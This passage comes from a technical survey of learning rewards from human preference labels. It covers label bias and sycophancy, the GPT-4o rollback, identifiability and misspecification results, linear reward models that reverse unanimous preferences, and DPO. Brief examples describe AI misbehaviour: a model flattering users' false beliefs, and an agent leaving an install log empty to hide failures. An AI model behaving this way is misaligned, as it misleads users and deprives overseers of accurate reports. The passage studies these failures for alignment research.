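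The researchers also used a reward model for best-of-$N$ selection among ordinary responses. Increasing $N$ raised the rate of sycophantic answers where the reward model had favoured endorsement in the earlier test, and lowered it where the model had favoured correction. This supports their account of how optimisation amplifies a tilt in the rewards. It does not show that annotators caused the tilt, since the experiment did not measure what annotators preferred, and limited data or imperfect fitting can also produce one. For evidence about annotators' preferences, they cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that annotators were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

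Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may hold the false belief in the prompt. They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. To apply it, developers need a way to detect agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false, and the labels don't provide either.

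OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI reported that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

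Adding this signal meant that the model was trained partly to get users' approval. The people who rated the answers had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation. The case is only suggestive, however, because OpenAI changed several things at once and named the new signal as one possible contributor. Its trials with small groups of users could not provide an independent check, because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

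### Learning values or learning ratings

These cases are relevant to a dispute about what would happen if a system fitted human ratings perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns their ratings faithfully also learns the errors. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects training to align a system to the rating process rather than to the values behind it, including whatever fools the raters. Others are more optimistic. They point out that neural networks can learn well from data with many random labelling errors, and argue that an AI with slightly biased values would still be acceptable.

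If every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being flipped, whatever the responses are, a preference probability $\omega$ becomes $\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)(\omega-\tfrac12)$. With $\eta=0.2$, a 90% preference falls to 74%, which reduces the score gap from 2.20 to 1.05 but leaves the same response ahead. Borda counts shrink towards one half by the same factor, so fitted scores that follow the Borda count also keep their order. Collecting more labels makes up for the weaker signal.

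Yudkowsky's argument requires errors that make the wrong label more likely than the right one, rather than random errors. For example, evaluators may think a hand in front of a ball is grasping it. More labels do not correct these errors, and adding annotators helps only if they don't share the mistake. Such errors clearly occur, although nobody has measured how common they are across all the labels that developers use. His further conclusion, that perfectly maximising ratings would be fatal, also requires a system that can find disastrous outcomes that raters approve of.

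Wentworth's view needs an additional premise about learning, because predicting the raters' errors lowers the expected loss but can lower it very little. Suppose that raters choose the wrong response 70% of the time on 1% of pairs. Suppose also that a function representing their values predicts a 30% chance of a wrong choice on those pairs and matches the raters' choice probabilities exactly on all others. Learning the errors would lower the average loss by only 0.0034. Whether training finds this improvement depends on the hypothesis class, the amount of data and which of several well-fitting functions training tends to select.

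A slight bias is tolerable if, after adding a suitable constant, the learned score is within $\varepsilon$ of the intended score for every response the policy could give. The response with the highest learned score then falls short of the best response by at most $2\varepsilon$ in intended score, because the learned score is at most $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen response and at most $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one.

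A small bias in the labels can still produce a large error in the learned reward. Suppose annotators prefer a response that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it 60% of the time, only 10 percentage points from an even split. A reward model that fits these labels scores the endorsement about 0.4 points higher, which is the log-odds of 60%. If the designers value the correction 5 points more, the learned gap is wrong by about 5.4 points.

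A small average error on the annotators' comparisons does not guarantee it either, because the policy changes during training. In the CUDA example, the learned values are exactly right for ordinary installations, successful or failed, and wrong only when the log is empty. During training, the agent learns to leave the log empty whenever an installation fails.

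## What can no number of labels or demonstrations settle?

Even if annotators made no mistakes and the learner knew exactly how they chose, several reward functions could fit the same data perfectly. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, except for differences that do not matter. Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of what a person does rather than from labels of which option she prefers.

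### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every policy optimal. A learner that watches a perfect driver therefore can't rule out that the driver doesn't care about crashing.

Rewards that do distinguish good behaviour from bad can also be interchangeable. Suppose an agent is either in a workshop or in a garden, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. It earns 1 point for each step it stays in the garden and nothing otherwise, and each step's reward counts $\gamma=0.9$ times as much as the previous one's. The best policy is to go to the garden and stay there. Now give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for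 moving from $s$ to $s'$. With a potential of 0 for the workshop and 10 for the garden, the rewards change as follows.

| Step | Original reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the workshop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop to garden | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Garden to workshop | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The new reward seems to describe an agent that likes arriving in the garden but gets nothing from being there. Yet the best policy is the same, because the added amounts cancel along any path that starts in $s_0$:

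$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every path from the same starting state gains or loses the same total, so the paths keep their order. This change is called potential shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number preserve optimal policies, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the environment. They also traced some well-known bugs in hand-designed bonuses to rewards without this form. For example, if a designer adds the 9 points for arriving in the garden but leaves the other rewards unchanged, the agent earns 18 points by going there and staying, but about 47 by walking back and forth.

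When a chatbot gives a single reply, the prompt is the starting state and the episode ends after the reply, so potential shaping adds the same constant to the score of every response to that prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine this constant.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward, called invariances, leave each kind of data unchanged. Besides potential shaping, one invariance concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose an action is like tossing a fair coin. A reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails averages 5, as does −90 for heads and 100 for tails. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour can't show how the reward is distributed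 among the outcomes.

The table uses two models of how people choose. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures her consistency. Noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to each path's total reward.

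| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of complete paths | At least positive rescaling, potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and any change to unreachable steps |
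| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | The same, except for rescaling |
| Noisy comparisons of path segments of every length | Only changes to the rewards for impossible steps |

An ambiguity in the learned reward is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result. For example, the unknown constant doesn't affect how a policy chooses among responses to a single prompt. But if a developer discards every answer that scores below zero, the constant affects which answers are discarded, and the labels contain no information about it.

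The same reward can be safe in one setting and misleading in another. In the workshop example, a potential of 100 for the garden gives rewards of 90 for arriving, −9 for each step there and −100 for leaving. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent still goes to the garden and stays. A later agent with $\gamma=0.99$ gives more weight to the future. For this agent, staying in the garden forever has a discounted total reward of −900, so it never leaves the workshop. Under the original reward, it would still go to the garden.

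Redistribution causes a similar problem. If the coin is later biased to give 90% heads, the first reward averages 9 and the second averages −71, even though the two were indistinguishable when the coin was fair. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's effects change, then for any expected value, some reward gives the action that value while still fitting the old behaviour perfectly. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

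### How noise reveals the size of a preference

Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones, which reveal only the order of the annotator's values. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds of her choices equal the gaps between those values. Suppose she chooses $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 95% of the time and $a$ over $c$ 98% of the time. The gaps are then about 1, 3 and 4, and we can set the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 4, 3 and 0.

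The sizes of the values matter when an agent has to take a risk. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have values of 4, 3 and 0, getting $b$ for certain is better than an even chance of $a$ or $c$, which averages 2. The order alone doesn't determine this choice. Skalse and colleagues find that, as a result, error-free comparisons may not be enough even to find an optimal policy when outcomes are uncertain.

But the inferred sizes depend on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose the annotator instead chooses each response in proportion to its value, as in the original form of the Bradley–Terry model. If she values $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 55, 20 and 1, she again chooses $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 95% of the time and $a$ over $c$ 98% of the time. Now the even chance of $a$ or $c$ has an average value of 28, so the gamble is better than $b$. More labels on these pairs cannot show which account is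 right, because both fit every probability exactly. In general, replacing the values $v$ in the formula with any strictly increasing function $h(v)$ can produce the same labels from a different set of values.

Asking about the gamble directly would help. Skalse and colleagues show that if an annotator compares lotteries over paths and prefers the one with the higher expected value, her answers determine the total reward of each path up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. This requires an assumption about her attitude to risk instead of one about her mistakes.

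### Identifiability under partial return and regret

The quantity annotators compare also affects what unlimited labels can determine. They may compare segments by partial return, the total reward collected in a segment, or by regret, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if any reward that reproduces all its labels has the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial-return model is not always identifiable.

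In every state, at least one action is optimal and has zero regret, and no action has negative regret, so the segments with the lowest regret are exactly those in which every decision is optimal. If a learned reward orders all segments by regret in the same way as the true reward, it has the same lowest-regret segments and therefore the same optimal actions. This holds with or without noise, provided that the labels compare segments from all parts of the environment.

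Suppose annotators judge the delivery robot by partial return and compare only two-step segments from before it reaches the goal. The robot loses 1 point per step. Adding 2 points to the reward for each step raises both partial returns by 4, so every label stays the same. But the robot now earns 1 point per step while it avoids the goal, so it never arrives. Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the added constant.

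Regret labels cannot fully determine the reward, because potential shaping does not change them. In the workshop table, for example, leaving the garden has a regret of 1.9 under both the original reward and the reshaped one. A reward that fits regret labels may therefore fail when the environment changes. If annotators really chose between segments by partial return, with some noise, their labels on segments of every length would determine the reward for every possible step.

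### Cake, salad and competence

All these results assume that the learner knows how a person's rewards produce her choices. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is far worse. For example, if a woman always picks cake over salad, at least three explanations fit her choices.

| Her reward | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Cake 1, salad 0 | She picks the option with the higher reward |
| Cake 0, salad 1 | She picks the option with the lower reward |
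| Cake 0, salad 0 | She picks cake whatever the rewards are |

In the first explanation, she loves cake and chooses competently, while in the second she loves salad and always chooses against her own preference. Watching her choose cake a thousand more times would not show which explanation is right, because she would choose cake under all three.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and they look for pairs of a planner and a reward that produce the observed policy. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Observing the person in more environments does not remove this ambiguity, since the planner can specify what she does in each of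 them. An agent that acts without information about the true reward can also do very badly. They cite a theorem that, whatever policy the agent follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the greatest loss any policy could have under any reward.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, but that does not rule out absurd ones here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations in the table, extended to everything a person does, each add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest available. All three are absurd. Even the first becomes so once it covers a whole life, because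 it gives a reward of 1 to every action the person takes and 0 to every other, which means that a chess player who blunders wanted to blunder.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ produce the observed behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying $p$. The second pair takes only a few more instructions to specify.

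Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased people are in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human irrationality would have to include the size of each effect. This claim is a conjecture, and all comparisons of program length depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that a preference for simplicity does not identify what a person wants.

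### Assumptions and evidence that could help

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that adults can usually get what they want from a short menu, which rules out the incompetent salad-lover. The Bradley–Terry model includes a similar assumption, that an annotator is more likely to choose the response she values more. Without it, the labels would fit equally well if every score had the opposite sign and annotators tended to choose the response they valued less.

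Nobody who trains reward models seriously worries about this reversal, but the result matters more for choices that might reflect either a value or a mistake. Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. They may value the extra detail, or they may mistake length for quality. The longer answer's 0.4-point lead in reward is justified only in the first case. The labels are the same in both cases, so a learner that corrects for length must base the correction on something other than the labels.

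Asking annotators why they chose the longer answer is useful in practice, but their explanations are also behaviour, and a learner needs an assumption about whether they are honest and accurate. A planner that deliberately outputs false explanations would fit the same transcript.

One could also examine how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The same action is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But one would still have to establish that the program's variables mean what their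 names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

A learner can also try to infer people's biases from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work in which Shah and colleagues learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, and reports that this approach had significant practical difficulties. Other researchers have built specific biases into the model by hand, such as a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. Both approaches can reduce the ambiguity, but their assumptions may be wrong.

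### Which models of behaviour tolerate mistakes?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how far a person can depart from the assumed model of behaviour before a learner with unlimited demonstrations draws false conclusions. They studied three common models. In the first, people always act optimally, and in the second, they are Boltzmann-rational. In the third, called maximum causal entropy, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

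The last two can favour different actions, although they sound alike. Suppose one door leads to a prize worth 1 point and another leads to a choice of four prizes worth half a point each. With $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann-rational person opens the first door 62% of the time. If the bonus has a weight of 1, a maximum-causal-entropy person gets an extra $\log 4$, or about 1.39, from choosing among the four prizes at random, so she opens the second door 71% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly infer from her choices that she prefers the prizes behind the second door.

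| Model that the learner assumes | Departures after which the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight for the bonus, and some others that have no simple description |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust of the three and the optimality model the least. But even the Boltzmann model gives only a limited guarantee. Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes 50% of the time, the second-best 20% and the worst 30%. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model identifies the best route but ranks the worst above the second-best, so it will give bad advice when the best route is closed. To guarantee that the learner ranks all policies correctly, the model must be right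 about everything except $\beta$.

Except in special cases, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor $\gamma$ or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate call the result for $\gamma$ surprising, since researchers often choose $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily. But their standard requires exactly the right optimal policies, and they expect a small error in $\gamma$ to produce policies that are approximately right.

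Learning from preference labels has only part of the Boltzmann model's robustness. If exact Bradley–Terry scores exist and annotators choose the better response more than half the time in every pair, the scores put the responses in the right order. If exact scores don't exist, the fitted scores can put responses in the wrong order, as they did when the fitted model ranked $v$ above $u$ although the majority preferred $u$. The theorem for demonstrations does not cover the corresponding case, because its definition of robustness excludes data that the assumed model cannot produce.

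### Can a small mistake cause a large error?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one yields a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$ and measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's.

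The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the learner's squared error in the reward parameter $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible value.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner's model of her behaviour is right except that it leaves out her irrational attraction, when $\theta$ is near 0, to a tiny interval around the number 1. If $\theta$ is near 0 and she chooses 1, the learner wrongly infers that $\theta$ is near 1. The model is still almost right, because the interval is tiny. If the interval is a millionth wide and the attraction makes each number in it a thousand times more likely,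 she chooses a number there less than 0.1% of the time.

The result may have little practical importance, because the proof starts with the data and constructs a person whose bias affects exactly the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and a person with this bias would rarely produce the misleading data.

The encouraging result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in $\theta$, which means that it curves downward everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones and $D$ the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions at $\theta^*$. Then the expected squared error satisfies

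$$\mathbb E\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\le\frac{2D}{c}.$$

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss of the assumed model. Since $\tilde\theta$ minimises $L$, the curvature implies that $L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)\ge\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The loss at $\theta^*$ exceeds the unavoidable loss by exactly $D$, and the loss at $\tilde\theta$ can't be below it. The difference is therefore at most $D$, which gives the bound.

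The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the error itself. The bound also depends heavily on $c$. In a Bradley–Terry model with a single unknown score gap, the curvature is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 28% and 72%, $c$ is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.005 allows an error of at most 0.22 in the gap. If they can be as high as 99%, $c$ is about 0.01, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.

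Concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple 3-by-3 grid can violate this condition. In their example, going up is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so an observed move upward fits both a low and a high value of $\theta$. Neural networks generally do not satisfy the condition in their weights either.

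The researchers also tested the relationship in simulations. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In each case, a smaller mistake in the assumed model of the person went with a smaller error in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred reward became more accurate.

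These experiments are encouraging but very simple. The learner had to infer only one number, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. It chose from 64 candidate values in the grid worlds and 32 in the game. A reward model for text has to score a very wide range of responses and can be wrong in many more ways.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild mistakes in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The two conclusions are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one value of $\theta$, and their bound is useful only if the data do so strongly. If two very different rewards lead to almost the same behaviour, $c$ is close to zero and the bound allows a very large error. Better models of people therefore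 help most where the data already carry a lot of information about the reward. Even a small parameter error does not guarantee good behaviour, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Options that a person did not have

A learner can have a correct model of how a person chooses but be wrong about which options she had, an error called choice-set misspecification. Suppose that a Boltzmann-rational customer with $\beta=1$ values salad at 3, cake at 1 and fruit at 0, but her café has run out of salad. She picks cake 73% of the time and fruit the rest. If the learner's model includes salad among the options, it treats every visit as a rejection of salad, and the value it assigns to her favourite food falls without bound as the number of visits grows. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which shows that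 mistakes about the available options are catastrophic in some cases.

The opposite mistake can be much less serious. Suppose salad was available, but the learner doesn't know this and ignores the visits on which she ate it. On the remaining visits she still chooses cake over fruit by the same ratio, so the learner gets the gap between cake and fruit right and only lacks an estimate for salad.

In RLHF, this problem mainly affects answers that people write themselves. An annotator may write a long proof because she doesn't know the short one. If a learner treats her answer as a choice from all possible texts, it will infer that she prefers long proofs. A comparison avoids this mistake by showing her both proofs, but she still has to read them. If she accepts the first response without reading the second, her label contains no information about the second. Developers can limit the damage by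 showing the responses in random order, so that such labels weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them. With a fixed order, the labels would favour whichever response came first.

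## What does the hypothesis class rule out, and what does a larger one cost?

Even with unlimited labels from annotators who judge perfectly, a reward model can also go wrong because it can represent only some functions. It gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can use only the information it can extract from the prompt and the response, and it may be able to combine that information only in certain ways, such as adding up weighted features.

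### Missing features and missing shapes

Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, which has a weight of 2. Every pair of responses differs by one unit in accuracy and one unit in length, so annotators choose the more accurate response with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. The more accurate response is also longer in 80% of pairs.

Now suppose that the reward model can measure length but not accuracy, perhaps because checking the claims would require a source that it can't consult. The longer response wins 88% of the time when it is the more accurate one and 12% of the time when it is not. Overall it wins

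$$0.8\times0.881+0.2\times0.119=0.728$$

of the comparisons. The best weight on length is the log odds of this figure, about 0.99, although no annotator cares about length at all. The trained policy can then gain 0.99 points by padding an answer with one more unit of text. More labels would only estimate the 0.99 more precisely.

A model that measures both features must match two probabilities. The more accurate response wins 88% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so the accuracy weight plus the length weight must equal 2, and so must the accuracy weight minus the length weight. The only solution is 2 for accuracy and 0 for length. The average loss falls from 0.58 to 0.37, and this drop is the approximation error of the model that measures only length.

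The weight of 0.99 also depends on which pairs the developers chose. The length-only model would learn a weight of 0 if the more accurate response were longer in half of the pairs, and −0.99 if it were longer in 20% of them. A model with both features would learn a weight of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length in all these cases.

A model can also have the right feature but be unable to represent how preferences depend on it. Suppose that annotators value medium-length answers at 2 points and both short and long ones at 0. A model that multiplies length by a weight can favor longer answers or shorter ones, but not medium ones. If every pair comes up equally often, its best weight is 0, so it predicts an even split in comparisons that the medium answer wins 88% of the time. A model that can also use the square of the length can fit all the labels exactly.

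### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference

A limited functional form can make a reward model score one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. This is worse than an inaccurate prediction, and economists call it a failure of Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard training can produce this failure when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when only the scoring head is trained.

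For example, suppose annotators compare four answers to one question. Every annotator gives an answer 1 point for each 50 percentage points of accuracy. 80% of annotators also add 2 points for every 100 words, while the other 20% subtract 2. Each annotator always chooses the answer they gave more points, and annotators compare every pair 100 times. The reward model has the right two features, accuracy and length, and each annotator's values are a weighted sum of them.

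| Answer | Words | Claims that are correct | Actual wins out of 300 | Predicted wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 100% | 240 | 241 | 1.815 |
| Medium | 200 | 50% | 180 | 178 | 1.017 |
| Short, original | 100 | 50% | 40 | 91 | 0 |
| Short, corrected | 100 | 51% | 140 | 90 | −0.004 |

All the annotators prefer the corrected short answer to the original, but the fitted model scores it slightly lower. The model has learned to add 1.02 to the score for every 100 words and subtract 0.22 for every 50 percentage points of accuracy, although all the annotators value accuracy. If the policy later wrote a short answer with no errors, the model would score it 0.22 below the original, even though half of the original's claims are wrong.

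The weight on accuracy is negative because of the disagreement about length. Annotators split 80–20 both when two answers differ by 100 words and when they differ by 200, so the labels are fitted better if the long answer scores less than twice as high as the medium one. A weight on length alone would make its score exactly twice as high. The long answer is also the only very accurate one, so a negative weight on accuracy lowers its score and improves the fit. The unanimous comparison pushes the weight in the positive direction, but only weakly, because the two short answers differ in accuracy by a single percentage point.

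With a freely adjustable score for each answer, the corrected version would score higher, since the fitted scores would follow the Borda count and it wins 140 comparisons to the original's 40. That result depends on each response's predicted wins being equal to its actual wins. A linear model has no separate score for each response, so it has to satisfy only one condition per feature:

$$\sum_i x_{ik}\,\big(\text{predicted wins}_i-\text{actual wins}_i\big)=0,$$

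where $x_{ik}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in response $i$. Errors can therefore cancel between responses. In the table, the model predicts 50 wins too few for the corrected answer and 51 too many for the original.

The theorem holds for the logistic loss and for any other convex loss that never decreases as the model moves further towards the wrong order, provided that the loss can fall below its value at a tie. Ge and colleagues also show that training a linear reward model can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking even when some linear reward would reproduce it. Using only the majority's choice in each pair would not fix the unanimity problem, because they prove that every linear rule based only on those choices sometimes violates unanimity too.

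### Does a richer class restore unanimity?

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to polynomials of any fixed degree and, with suitable limits on the size of the weights, to networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. The construction for polynomials of degree $k$ uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. But for any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one its own score, so the Borda result applies again. A larger class therefore makes the failure harder to construct but doesn't rule it out, because the number of possible responses has no comparable limit.

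Limits on the weights can cause the same failure with only one annotator. In an example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy, the annotator values accuracy twice as much as detail. Answer $a$ has one unit more detail than $b$, and answer $c$ has 0.05 units less detail than $b$ but 0.05 units more accuracy. She ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit gives detail a weight of almost exactly 1 and accuracy about 0.02, which puts $b$ above $c$. Under this limit, raising one weight lowers the other, and the best fit favors the feature that varies most in the comparisons. Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect without an explicit limit, because large reward gaps fit poorly when some labels contradict them.

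Large groups of people are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each applied to every pair. A response that is both less helpful and more harmful could then receive the higher reward. But all these proofs rely on specially constructed sets of responses, and none measures how often the failure happens in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear case as a convenient simplification, since developers often train the features along with the head.

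One possible remedy is a voting rule, designed by Ge and colleagues, that always outputs a linear reward and respects both unanimity and the majority's ranking where there is one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for linear rewards that violated both properties less often than linear Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real preference data. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the usual loss and change the data. If the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions of the feature space and have the same size, linear training respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict the majority's ranking. Comparisons of real text are not spread this evenly, so developers would have to select or reweight pairs to approximate this condition.

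### Models that compare two responses directly

Unlike these changes, a general preference model removes the restriction to one number per response. It takes both responses as input and returns the probability that the first is better. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a preference model as any function from a prompt and two responses to a number between 0 and 1. Such a function can represent a cycle. The definition also allows a model to favour whichever response comes first, so developers may have to require that the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1.

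Suppose that annotators choose $a$ over $b$ 60% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 70% of the time and $c$ over $a$ 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry training gives $b$ and $c$ equal scores and puts $a$ 0.41 lower. The trained model therefore predicts that annotators choose $b$ over $a$ 60% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. A general preference model can match all three probabilities.

However, it doesn't provide a score to maximise, so the policy needs a different objective. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, which picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. In this example it picks $a$ with probability 1/3, $b$ with probability 1/2 and $c$ with probability 1/6. For a single prompt, Nash learning from human feedback leads to the same lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

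A more flexible model needs more labels. With ten responses to a prompt, a score model has nine independent score differences to estimate, while an unrestricted preference model has 45 separate probabilities. By a standard large-sample approximation, estimating $d$ free quantities from $n$ labels adds about $d/(2n)$ to the expected loss. With 1,000 labels, this is 0.0045 for the score model and 0.0225 for the unrestricted model, so the unrestricted model needs about five times as many labels for the same estimation error.

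If the best scores still have an average divergence of 0.01 from the true preferences, they predict better on average than the general model until there are roughly 1,800 labels, even though they cannot represent the cycles. Scores also extend to pairs that nobody has compared, since comparing nine pairs in a chain is enough to predict all 45. A neural network that reads both responses shares its parameters across pairs, so it may need far fewer than 1,800 labels to predict better than scores do. But this requires assuming some regularity across pairs, which also restricts the class.

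### Separate reward models and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) restricts the class differently, because the policy itself provides the scores. As we saw with best-of-$N$ data, the policy that best balances a reward $r$ against the penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(q,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)}+c(q).$$

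DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant $c(q)$ cancels, and adjusts the policy until its implicit scores fit the labels. The hypothesis class is therefore the set of score functions that correspond to policies the network can represent.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with the two-stage method, which first trains a separate reward model. They assumed that true Bradley–Terry scores generate the labels, and measured each policy by its average true score minus the penalty. A simple example shows why the outcome depends on which class is too small.

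Suppose a cautious answer is worth 0, a good answer 1 and a dangerous answer −5. The reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, annotators compare every pair equally often, and $\tau=1$. A restricted model cannot distinguish the good answer from the dangerous one, so it must give them the same score or the same probability.

| Reward model separates good from dangerous? | Policy separates them? | Two-stage result (cautious / good / dangerous) | DPO result (cautious / good / dangerous) |
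|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 27% / 73% / 0.2% | 27% / 73% / 0.2% |
| Yes | No | 79% / 11% / 11% | 46% / 27% / 27% |
| No | Yes | 46% / 27% / 27% | 27% / 73% / 0.2% |
| No | No | 46% / 27% / 27% | 46% / 27% / 27% |

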